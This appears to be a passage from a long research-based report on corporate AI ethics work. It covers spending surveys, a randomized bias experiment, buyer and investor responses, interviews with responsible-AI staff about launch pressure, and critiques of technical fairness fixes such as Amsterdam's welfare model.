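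In a newer survey, IBM (2026) questioned 2,000 senior executives between January and April 2026. According to Athens CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026), companies that built controls into their AI systems had 18% higher operating margins and used much less of their AI budget. This doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because controls and ethics spending are different things. But a company that sells AI governance can use either result in its marketing, and neither shows that governance caused the higher profits.

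### An experiment on reducing bias

Random assignment avoids these problems because, on average, it spreads experience, skill and motivation evenly across the groups. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) used random assignment with about 400 machine-learning engineers to study what makes engineers build less biased models. Most were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers.

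Each engineer built a model to predict people's math scores from the kind of information found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The scores came from an international test of adults, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare every prediction with the person's actual score. They also ran the models on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

The control group received training data that left out some kinds of people, as a company's own records often do. An employer, for instance, knows how well its employees perform but not how well rejected applicants would have performed. Other engineers received one of three kinds of help:

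- representative training data
- the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the missing people

Within every group, Cowgill and colleagues also varied the rewards for good performance at random.

Representative data reduced bias, and flawed data was its main cause. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with good data worked longer on their models and responded more strongly to rewards, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more.

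The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing random error rather than bias, such as consistently scoring women too low. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it to reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice. Overall, the engineers who received it built worse models than those who received only the reminder. A company that counts how many employees have received ethics guidance may therefore learn little about whether its products have improved.

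Women, engineers from minority groups and people who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias did not write less biased models. But men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's. In the start-up survey, 69% of companies had hired a woman or a programmer from an under-represented minority, while 46% had considered gender or racial diversity when selecting training data. The experiment suggests that choosing better data reduces bias more than hiring a more diverse team does, though there are other good reasons to hire fairly.

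These results make cheap ethics programmes look less promising. A reminder costs almost nothing but did little to reduce bias, while representative data can be expensive, as Sony found when it paid for photographs. Cowgill and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other settings. The engineers had no customers, so the experiment can't show whether a less biased model earns more money.

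### What buyers say they would pay

Researchers can estimate what an ethical feature is worth to buyers by asking them to choose repeatedly between imaginary products with different features and prices. From the choices, they calculate how much each feature raises a product's appeal and how much each extra euro lowers it:

willingness to pay = appeal added by the feature ÷ appeal lost per euro

If a clear explanation of the product's decisions adds 0.6 points of appeal and each extra euro on the price removes 0.2, the typical buyer would pay up to €3 more for the explanation.

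König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, applied this method to personal AI assistants. Their sample of more than 1,000 people in Germany valued explanations but hardly cared about energy efficiency. Even a small extra cost cancelled the appeal of explanations. König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand is unlikely to make AI explainable and environmentally sustainable, and that regulation will be needed.

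A Japanese study, Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), found similar priorities. Consumers valued transparency above performance, and performance above environmental sustainability, but were still reluctant to choose expensive assistants. Transparency helps the buyer, while lower energy use mostly benefits other people. Both studies therefore fit the theory that companies can charge only for benefits their customers receive.

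Studies that leave out price tend to make ethics look more popular than it is when people are buying. *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021) describes eight imaginary systems that differ in whether they have properties such as fairness, privacy and accuracy. One system had every property at no extra cost. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked people to choose between two systems in 11 rounds, with four ethical attributes in each round. These studies can show whether people rank privacy above fairness, but not whether they would pay for either.

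Even the studies that include prices have two weaknesses. People choosing between imaginary products don't spend real money, so they may exaggerate how much they care about ethics. And consumers choosing an AI assistant for themselves are a poor guide to how an employer would choose a hiring tool. An employer may pay for a bias audit because it fears a lawsuit, even if it cares little about applicants. Good evidence on real purchases is missing. A software seller could collect it by offering the same hiring tool with and without an independent audit, varying the price at random and recording what employers buy.

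### What share prices reveal

If investors expect an ethical failure to cost a company money, its share price should fall when they learn of it. To test this, researchers use an event study, which compares the price change with the change they would have expected that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If α is zero and β is one, a share that falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1% has an abnormal return of −3%.

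This calculation can be wrong if the news also moves the market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) notes that news about one AI company can affect related industries and sometimes the whole market. If the scandal caused the market's 1% fall in the example, the scandal's full effect on the share was −4%, so the method understates the damage.

Small samples are a more basic problem. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, but it covers only five American firms. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would produce almost the same average, and the 85% loss would probably be due mainly to something other than AI. The figure is too unreliable to use as a typical cost of an AI failure.

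*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, by Keil, Martin and Schiereck, used a much larger sample of 526 announcements about AI by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Share prices fell by an average of 0.176% over three days, which would be €17.6 million for a company worth €10 billion. But the announcements were about AI in general, so the result doesn't measure what investors think of ethics work.

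*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by type of AI risk and measures how each company's shares respond to changes in the coverage. For one type of risk, a portfolio that bought the most responsive shares and sold the least responsive earned an extra 0.49% to 0.57% a month, after allowing for other known influences on returns. More coverage of this risk tended to coincide with clearer policy, so investors may have been reacting to regulation. The study measures companies' exposure to news, and a company can be highly exposed however much it spends on ethics.

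Investors also can't react to harms they never hear about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved disclosed to investors. The disclosures covered system failures far more often than social harms, and companies seemed to close this gap only where somebody could hold them to account. The study leaves linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices to future research, so it isn't yet clear whether companies failed to disclose real financial risks or the harms cost them nothing.

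None of these studies isolates the effect of ethics spending on a company's value, and there is no comparable evidence on sales. Companies rarely announce ethics budgets separately, and a scandal shows how much a failure cost but not whether more ethics work would have prevented it.

### How to isolate the effect

Randomized experiments on practitioners are rare, but a company with many product teams could run one. It could give a randomly chosen half of the teams an ethics specialist and a budget for better data, and offer the other half the same help a year later. Someone who did not know which teams had received help would then record launch dates, revenue, complaints and error rates.

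Profit would be the hardest result to measure, because a product's revenue depends on so many other things. A common rule for the number of teams needed in each group is

n = 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is how much the result normally varies between teams and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. This gives the trial about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If revenue growth typically varies by 30 percentage points and ethics work adds 5, the trial needs 576 teams in each group. Few companies have that many. An effect of 15 points would need only 64 in each, so a trial might more easily detect a large fall in error rates than a small rise in revenue.

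Such a trial would miss any benefit that all the teams share. If ethics work improves the company's reputation, customers may buy more from every team, including those without a specialist. Measuring that benefit requires a comparison between companies, which a new law can make possible. Researchers could take the change in sales of hiring tools in New York after it required bias audits and subtract the change over the same period in a city without the requirement. If sales grew 4% in New York and 7% in Chicago, the estimated effect would be −3 percentage points, provided sales would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both cities. But because the law applies to every employer that uses such tools in New York, this would measure the effect of compulsory audits rather than the advantage a seller gains by volunteering for one.

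Companies that run these tests should commit in advance to publishing the results, or the public may see only the favourable ones. They would also need to count harm to people outside the company, which their returns don't include.

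## Interviews with the people who do ethics work

A company can fund an ethics team and still launch a product with a fault that the team found. Spending surveys don't capture this, because they include the team's salaries whether or not anyone acts on its advice. Interviews with ethics staff are the best evidence of what happens between finding a problem and launching the product. Most of these staff describe colleagues who support their work in principle but have little reason to make time for it.

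### A review of 161 studies

The broadest account of this research is a review that Deng and colleagues published in August 2026. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched eight databases and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry.

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys featured in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and some studies used more than one method. Only three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The research therefore contains much about what staff experience but little evidence of what causes it.

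More than 120 of the papers, or about three-quarters, mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The review gives the same figure, "more than 120", for papers that report a lack of expertise. These figures count papers rather than companies or people, so a study in which two interviewees complained counts as much as one in which all 27 did. Researchers who set out to study obstacles are also likely to find some. But different research teams heard the complaint about priority in 2019 and were still hearing it in 2025, so it probably doesn't come only from a few unhappy employees.

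The participants were mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for how many studies included Americans, with 130 in one passage and about 38% in another. Five of its nine authors work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the conclusion that industry practice has improved. All nine had published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

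### What has improved

Until about 2022, many developers told researchers that they had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often acting on their own initiative or responding to a public scandal. In studies published since 2023, more developers describe established procedures, and some teams now look for bias while they are still deciding what a model should do. Companies have created jobs for responsible-AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some employees' performance targets include documenting a model's faults, and some teams have revised pay for data workers or offered them mental-health support.

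Two interview studies less than four years apart illustrate the change in jobs. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people at eight American technology companies in 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, and only five were contractors or volunteers. The groups are not strictly comparable, partly because Ahlawat and colleagues searched LinkedIn for people with titles such as "responsible AI".

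The same difficulty affects much of the evidence of progress. Once companies create jobs in fairness testing, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, who will describe more fairness testing. One study in the review, by Vaast, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported that the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

Greater awareness has not always made practitioners more skilled. Some practitioners in another study ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the results to defend their model. A company that counts such tests as ethics work would overstate what it is doing.

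### Who decides what launches

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that the main obstacle to ethics work was the power held by the people who launch products. They interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Most found product teams friendly. But product managers controlled the schedule, the engineers and the money for better data, and resisted advice that would delay a launch. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch.

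The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, but those still employed had more to lose, so it is unclear which way the refusals biased the results. Product managers might also have described the same launches differently.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff have far more control over measuring faults than over repairing them. Measurement rarely disrupts anyone's plans, but a repair can delay a launch or remove a feature the company wants to sell. One scientist who joined a major project was told "You have 3 months before we ship", and that it didn't matter what the scientist found. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

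In another case, an ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product. The product team considered the feature too exciting to restrict, so it kept it and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Product teams also tend to choose quick fixes when time is short. For example, one company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems.

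Many of these conflicts arise because product teams ask for advice late. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a summary of research by Ali and colleagues, describes ethics staff who were consulted so close to a launch that they could get only a few of the necessary fixes made. Some asked to delay the launch, but the manager in charge refused.

Early advice can also waste time. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed an employee of a large financial company who said that about 80% of the models its teams worked on were never used. At that rate, if a company spent ten hours reviewing each of 1,000 models at the outset, 8,000 of the 10,000 hours would go to models it later abandoned. A short questionnaire for every project, followed by a full review of the risky ones, would waste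 less time.

Some ethics staff don't want the final say. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers were the right people to decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Others saw their role as providing information and doubted that they knew enough to make the trade-offs. A company that leaves the decision to a product manager is therefore not necessarily ignoring its ethics team, but the manager's targets usually reward only one side of the trade-off.

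### Goals that do not fit the metrics

Those targets are typically figures such as revenue, clicks or monthly users. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that people will neglect work that such figures don't measure, and ethics staff describe this happening. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed often had to express their results as clicks, new users or customers retained. Volunteers struggled to explain their ethics work in performance reviews, so they could miss a promotion because they had helped with it.

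The burden of proof tends to fall on ethics staff. One person told Ali and colleagues about interning at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. The intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw anyone produce such evidence. Successful prevention is also hard to prove, because nobody can point to the harm that would otherwise have happened.

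Engineers often want a number to aim for. When one ethics worker recommended software that compares a model's performance across groups, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often no legal standard existed, and the right threshold depended on what the model was for. Some staff responded by trying to devise fairness metrics, which could help but took time away from fixing faults that nobody disputed.

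One team that spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues had added a fairness measure to its company's A/B testing platform, which compares versions of a product by showing them to different users. Engineers could then see fairness and business results side by side, but a member of the team said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem. This is weak evidence against the prediction that companies will do more about a harm once it becomes easier to measure, and a metric that affected someone's bonus would be a fairer test.

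### Goodwill, reorganisations and missing engineers

Without formal authority, ethics staff depend on people who are willing to help. The staff Ahlawat and colleagues studied held workshops, gave talks about other companies' failures and kept in touch with product teams to learn what they were planning. Engineers and scientists often did this in addition to their official duties, and it took time away from finding and repairing faults.

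Relying on goodwill can also direct ethics work to the wrong products. The product managers who cooperated often had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare, neither of which depends on how much harm their product might do. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large company who had never felt the need to consult its fairness team. The director said ethical problems rarely arose, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including the director's part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

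They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. This sample is far too small to give a reliable percentage, but it suggests that some ethics teams are almost unknown to the people whose decisions they are supposed to influence.

Frequent reorganisations damage the relationships that ethics staff rely on. The intern at the company that depended on engagement had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Product teams lose time too, but they usually keep the authority that comes with owning a product. An ethics worker whose influence depends on one sympathetic manager may have to start again when that manager moves.

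A shortage of engineers makes this dependence worse. According to Deng and colleagues, companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to core products first. An ethics team without its own engineers has to ask the product team for each fix, and sometimes for access to the product. One ethics worker had to write a program to collect a product's answers from the outside, because the product team had not supplied a test version that behaved like the real one.

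Staff bear part of the burden of ethics work. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left his job because he expected to discover a serious fault near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study reported burnout and said that people from marginalised groups often did the work as volunteers. An engineer who falls out with a manager can usually move to another team, but many companies have only one ethics team. Ethics budgets leave out volunteers' unpaid hours, so spending records understate the labour involved.

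### Start-ups and hard times

Several studies in the review found that start-ups have more trouble supporting ethics work than large companies do. People in one study of small businesses understood why they should test for bias but were too busy trying to stay in business. Size explains part of the difference, since one full-time ethics specialist would be a tenth of the staff at a ten-person company but a ten-thousandth at a company of 10,000.

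Start-ups may nevertheless have a stronger motive than large companies to take ethics seriously. An employee of a small company that makes hiring software told Wang and colleagues that the company would win no customers unless underserved communities and small businesses trusted it. A large company with a famous name can survive a scandal that would ruin a start-up. This could explain why so many start-ups in Bessen and colleagues' survey had ethical principles, even though few start-ups can afford a team to put them into practice.

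In larger companies, support for ethics work rises and falls with the economy. Participants in both 2023 studies said that hiring freezes and cuts had left them with fewer resources. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after the interview. One had informally taken over some of a laid-off senior ethics employee's work as a volunteer. The client in Kemell and Vakkuri's voice-recognition project made a similar choice when it needed to save money. A recession doesn't make a biased product less harmful, so these cuts suggest that companies treat the work as optional.

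### One bias fix from discovery to launch

An invented example shows how these obstacles combine. Ten weeks before launch, an ethics analyst finds the same gap as in the earlier hiring audit: the model wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 15% of qualified men. The training data included few people who had returned to work after a long break, and most people who do are women. To fix this properly, two engineers would have to spend six weeks gathering better data and retraining the model, at a cost of $80,000.

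The ethics team has no engineers, so the analyst asks the product manager for help. The manager agrees that the problem is serious and promises two engineers. The engineers ask how small the difference in error rates has to be. The four-fifths rule doesn't answer this because it applies to a model's selection rates, not to its error rates. The company's lawyers take two weeks to reply that no law sets a number.

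Six weeks before launch, a reorganisation moves the product manager to another division. The new manager has never heard of the promise and has targets for the launch date and the number of customers. Both engineers are now busy with a feature a large customer requested. One of them cares about the problem and spends a few evenings writing a rule that makes the model ignore gaps in employment. This lowers the error rate for women from 30% to 25%.

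At the launch meeting, the product manager shows that a six-week delay would cost $500,000 in sales. The analyst shows that the model still makes far more errors for women but can't estimate what this will cost the company. The director launches on time and schedules the full repair for the next quarter but assigns no one to do it. If 10,000 qualified women apply during that quarter, the model will reject 1,000 more of them than it would if its error rate were the same for women as for men.

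Nobody in this story opposes fairness, and the company would correctly record the analyst's salary as spending on ethics. But it would have paid to discover the fault and then left most of it unfixed. The delay also cost much more than the $80,000 repair, and that cost would not appear in an ethics budget.

Suppose a repair requires five things: early discovery, a willing manager, available engineers, an agreed target and a decision to wait. If each has an independent 70% chance, all five will occur about 17% of the time. Giving the ethics team its own engineers would raise the chance of a repair to 24%. A company rule that no model may launch until it meets a stated target would guarantee everything except early discovery, raising the chance of a repair to 70%. In real companies the chances are not independent, since a willing manager will usually find engineers. But the calculation suggests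 that more money can achieve little if the ethics team has no authority to delay a launch.

### What wins support

Wang and colleagues asked 16 practitioners at 13 companies what had persuaded their employers to give responsible AI more resources. Every participant mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned the law. The table combines their answers with those that Ahlawat and colleagues collected.

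| Argument to the company | Why it can work | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires this | Fines are concrete, and company lawyers can overrule managers | Harms that no law covers |
| This could become a scandal | Staff can point to other companies' failures | Some companies hide or avoid ethics work for fear of criticism |
| This will improve the product | It fits the product team's own goals | Faults that affect few users, and repairs that reduce sales |
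| Customers are asking for it | It promises sales soon | Harm to people who are not customers |
| It will set the company apart | It costs less than competing to build the largest models | Nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough |
| It will save work later | Emergency repairs are expensive | Teams that have to meet a deadline this quarter |

The legal argument can also backfire. Rules on sensitive personal data sometimes stop a company from collecting the information it needs to test for bias. One participant's company got around this by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender. Others said that companies feared even weak lawsuits, because the other side could demand internal documents and find something embarrassing. Costanza-Chock and colleagues' interviews with auditors suggest that this fear can also discourage a company from looking for faults.

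Practitioners also described ways to make agreement with product teams easier. One persuaded product teams to postpone launches by a fixed number of weeks, during which they had to show they were working on the problem. The teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. Another offered less compliance paperwork to teams that could show they had taken ethics into account. Some ethics and product teams shared formal targets, so both would be judged on the result.

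Compulsory reviews seem to provide the most authority. At a few companies, each product team completes an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee must approve sensitive uses, such as decisions about bail. At one company, the review was voluntary at first, and ethics staff had to beg people to attend. The company later made it a condition of release. Groups at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held wanted to go further and give employees, oversight committees and outside investors the power to stop an AI system.

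Some of the people Ali interviewed suggested paying a bonus when a team makes a product less biased or cancels one with a serious fault. This would offset the rewards for launching quickly, though teams might focus on the kinds of bias that are easiest to measure.

None of these studies compared similar companies with and without a given arrangement, so they can't establish how well any arrangement works. Wang and colleagues asked mainly about successes, so it is unclear how often the same arguments failed. Two of the three researchers worked for Arthur, a company in the responsible-AI business. The advice is best read as promising ideas from people with experience.

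### How a business case narrows the work

Winning support in these ways can change what ethics staff try to do. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ethics staff mostly succeed with problems that could lead to a lawsuit or scandal, or harm the product's quality. One product manager said fairness work was virtually impossible to get done if it addressed no legal risk in the near future and strongly hurt the product's results.

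An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used words such as "fairness" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach is sensible, and ethics work often does improve the product. But a company that measures quality by the number of satisfied users will rank problems by how many users they affect. It might fix a ten-second delay affecting 100,000 people before it fixes a fault that wrongly rejects 200 disabled job applicants.

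Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a member of a team that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until its company moved it to legal compliance. The member felt that the team now served the business instead of the people who used its products. An engineer they also interviewed wanted to promote better local civic information on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because it made up so little of the content.

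Staff also learned to ask for less when they expected a refusal. A company's record of rejected requests would therefore understate how much work its own experts thought necessary, as would a survey asking managers whether they had met the ethics team's requests.

A fairness test that a company justifies by its profits may still be better than no test, because the people whom the model would have harmed gain from it. Work that begins for business reasons can also grow. During periods of public unrest or elections, one engineer built a tool to distinguish kinds of sensitive content, and it later led to a broader project.

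Stronger laws would help with harms that don't affect profits, but companies can satisfy a vague law with procedures that change little. Deng and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. Employers set up personnel offices and formal procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of compliance even where treatment of employees had not improved. An AI law that requires only an ethics committee and a document could have the same effect, while a limit on a model's error rates would be harder to satisfy through procedures alone.

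### Whether technical safety teams fare better

Few of these studies included interviews with a technical safety team, so they can't show that companies treat social-impact work worse than technical safety work. Many of the obstacles would affect both. A six-week test of whether a model deceives its users would also delay a launch, and its results might be just as hard to turn into revenue. Reorganisations also break up safety researchers' working relationships.

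*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies about whether they could use methods from safety engineering to manage social and ethical risks. One method, used for spacecraft and nuclear power plants, involves listing every way a system could fail and ranking the failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The practitioners saw value in such a structure but expected it to be hard to fit into their fast-paced industry. Only two of the 30 were engineers, so the interviews provide little evidence of how the people building the products would have responded.

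The closest comparison available is with privacy and security. Several people told Ali and colleagues that their companies had formal checks for both, while ethics review was informal or absent. Product teams evidently tolerate time-consuming reviews when the company requires them. Security overlaps with technical safety, but checking ordinary software for security is very different from researching how to control advanced AI.

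One of Wang and colleagues' participants mentioned coworkers who cared deeply about AI safety and could be persuaded to care about fairness if someone presented it as a matter of safety and long-term benefit. Safety apparently appealed to some people at that company in a way that fairness did not. This is a single remark about what people valued, not what the company spent.

Most of the studies in the review also concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers could ask ethics staff and technical safety staff at the same developer how many engineers they have, how early they join a project and how often their findings have delayed a launch. If managers overruled both groups equally often, pressure to launch would explain this better than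 a preference for safety over ethics.

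## Reviews of computer science's methods and tools

Computer scientists usually respond to an ethical problem with a technical mitigation, which is a change to data, a model or software meant to reduce a harm. These changes can do a lot of good, but they don't change the system's purpose, how people use its output or how the company makes money. Reviews of research papers and ethics toolkits suggest that the preference for technical mitigations is widespread. A company with this preference could spend heavily on ethics and still put nearly all the money into technical mitigations.

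### From a social problem to a score

Suppose a city uses a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and asks a computer scientist to make it fair. The computer scientist would usually choose a measurable proxy for fairness, such as how often the model wrongly flags women and men. They would then pick a dataset, change the model until the proxy improves, and report the score next to those of earlier methods.

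Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe several ways of changing the model. Some researchers fix a definition of fairness and have the computer minimise unfairness and inaccuracy together. A simple version is

loss = prediction error + λ × |F(women) − F(men)|

where F is the share of correct applications in each group that the model wrongly flags, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to close the gap. Others adjust the training data, or build a "wrapper" that corrects the output of any existing model. The same code works for loans, hiring or bail, because nothing in it depends on what happens to the people the model flags.

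Researchers can compare methods directly by testing them on the same dataset, but they often choose a dataset because it is convenient or popular, according to *Bias Begins with Data* (2025). *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 200 datasets, which found that three popular ones, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, may be unsuitable as general tests of fairness. For example, a method that scores best on COMPAS, which contains records of American defendants, may still fail on Dutch welfare applications.

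### Equal error rates in a welfare check

In this invented example, the city receives 10,000 applications, half from women and half from men. In each group, 500 applications contain serious errors and 4,500 are correct. An investigation delays payment by four weeks. Engineers retrain the model until its error rates are the same for both groups.

| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
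|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct applications that the model flags | 900 (20%) | 450 (10%) | 675 (15%) | 675 (15%) |
| Faulty applications that the model flags | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |

The engineers could report that they had closed both gaps without reducing overall accuracy. There are now 225 fewer women waiting for money the city owes them, but 225 more men, so the total is still 1,350 people.

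The gap can also return once staff use the model. If caseworkers dismiss 40% of the mistaken flags on men but only 20% of those on women, 540 women and 405 men will face a needless investigation, even though the model's error rates are equal. If most faulty applications result from honest mistakes on a confusing form, a clearer form might do more good than any model.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire that takes the objection about purpose to an extreme. It applies the field's standards of fairness, accountability and transparency to an algorithmic system that turns old people into a nutritious slurry. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to alignment with a language model that selects victims according to a full range of human values. The satire shows that a system can meet all such standards and still be monstrous. It is less useful for assessing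 welfare checks, where many people accept the purpose but disagree about the means.

Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model. According to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, the city wanted its model to replicate the first screening by staff, who look for applications with mistakes and send the worrying ones to an investigator. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 data points and historical training data, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city found biased results in testing and revised the model. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the system.

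*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) presents the city's Smart Check project as an attempt to break with a decade of discriminatory algorithms. In the text published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning considered Smart Check a step towards fairer and more transparent welfare, while de Zwart saw a threat to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. The city's measurements were good enough to expose the bias and end the pilot, but a perfect score would not have answered de Zwart's objection. Many welfare recipients may share his view. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which safeguards such as a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

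### Five abstraction errors

Programmers rely on abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that this leads to errors when applied to fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, not of the software inside it. They describe five such errors, which they call traps.

In the framing trap, designers fail to account for the people who act on a model's output. Selbst and colleagues give the example of software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its makers might guarantee that racial disparity in its risk categories stays below some limit. But judges follow its recommendations inconsistently, so the guarantee may not hold for their decisions about whom to jail.

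The portability trap is assuming that a system that is fair in one setting will still be fair when moved to another. Even two courts may have different concerns about fairness, and a model that properly addresses one court's concerns may be wrong for the other.

The formalism trap is to treat fairness as a formula. Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, had unequal error rates for different groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness conflict and that mathematics can't choose between them. The welfare example shows how a conflict arises. The chance that a flagged application really is faulty is

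p × T ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

where p is the share of applications that are faulty, T is the share of faulty ones the model flags, and F is the share of correct ones it flags. After retraining, T is 70% and F is 15% for both sexes. If 10% of women's applications are faulty but 20% of men's are, a flag on a woman is right 34% of the time and a flag on a man 54%. Engineers could make those two figures equal, but only by making T or F unequal.

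The choice of fairness measure depends on what each kind of mistake does to people. When software screens job applications, wrongly rejecting someone ends their chances, while the employer loses only the time for an interview if the software wrongly accepts someone. In a criminal court, wrongly rating someone as dangerous can keep that person locked up. Legality also depends on more than outcomes. The four-fifths rule, which auditors often use as a pass mark, is only the first step in an American discrimination case. The employer can then argue that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative.

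Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a tool changes the people around it. Courts punish offenders for several reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation. A risk score measures only how dangerous someone is, so a judge who sees one in every case may come to give danger more weight than the other reasons. Judges may also defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resent it as interference by a private company.

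The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A designer who starts with a model and gradually accounts for more of its social setting may improve the model a great deal without asking whether anyone should build it.

Selbst and colleagues support these points with examples, so their paper doesn't establish how often researchers make each error. They do fairness research themselves and consider most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms, but they criticize the field's work as a whole.

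### What papers and toolkits emphasise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, measured what influential researchers present as the merits of their work. They chose 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In the main non-technical parts of each paper, they marked every quality that a sentence treated as desirable. They started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values they found. Two people annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of judgments, but their agreement about which values a paper contained was only moderate after allowing for chance.

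Of the 100 papers, 96 cited performance as a merit, 89 cited generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) and 77 cited novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The researchers named no social need for their work in 68 papers, and argued carefully that it would meet one in only four. Two papers mentioned that the work might do harm. The other 98 included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video.

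These papers were about machine learning in general, so they are weak evidence of how researchers approach ethics when it is their subject. Some technical papers, such as a proof that an algorithm runs faster, may not need to discuss social impact. The sample also ends in 2019, and conferences have changed since. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021 and rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year. It also reports that the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023.

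In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. They screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and analysed the 43 that contributed to understanding it. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of these, then discussed their differences until they agreed closely. They conclude that the research often favours technical precision over social and ethical questions. But they also found that 34 of the 43 papers made no explicit attempt to verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness. More technical work could help to fix this lack of testing.

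Toolkits are a better guide to what companies do, since technology companies make many of them. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) searched for ethics toolkits in May and June 2021 the way an engineer might, using Google and recent research papers. They found 57 and kept the 27 that gave specific guidance and showed signs of use. Technology companies had helped make 16 of the 27, and 11 included open-source code. The researchers recorded each toolkit's makers, audience and goals, then sorted passages about ethics, users and workplaces into themes.

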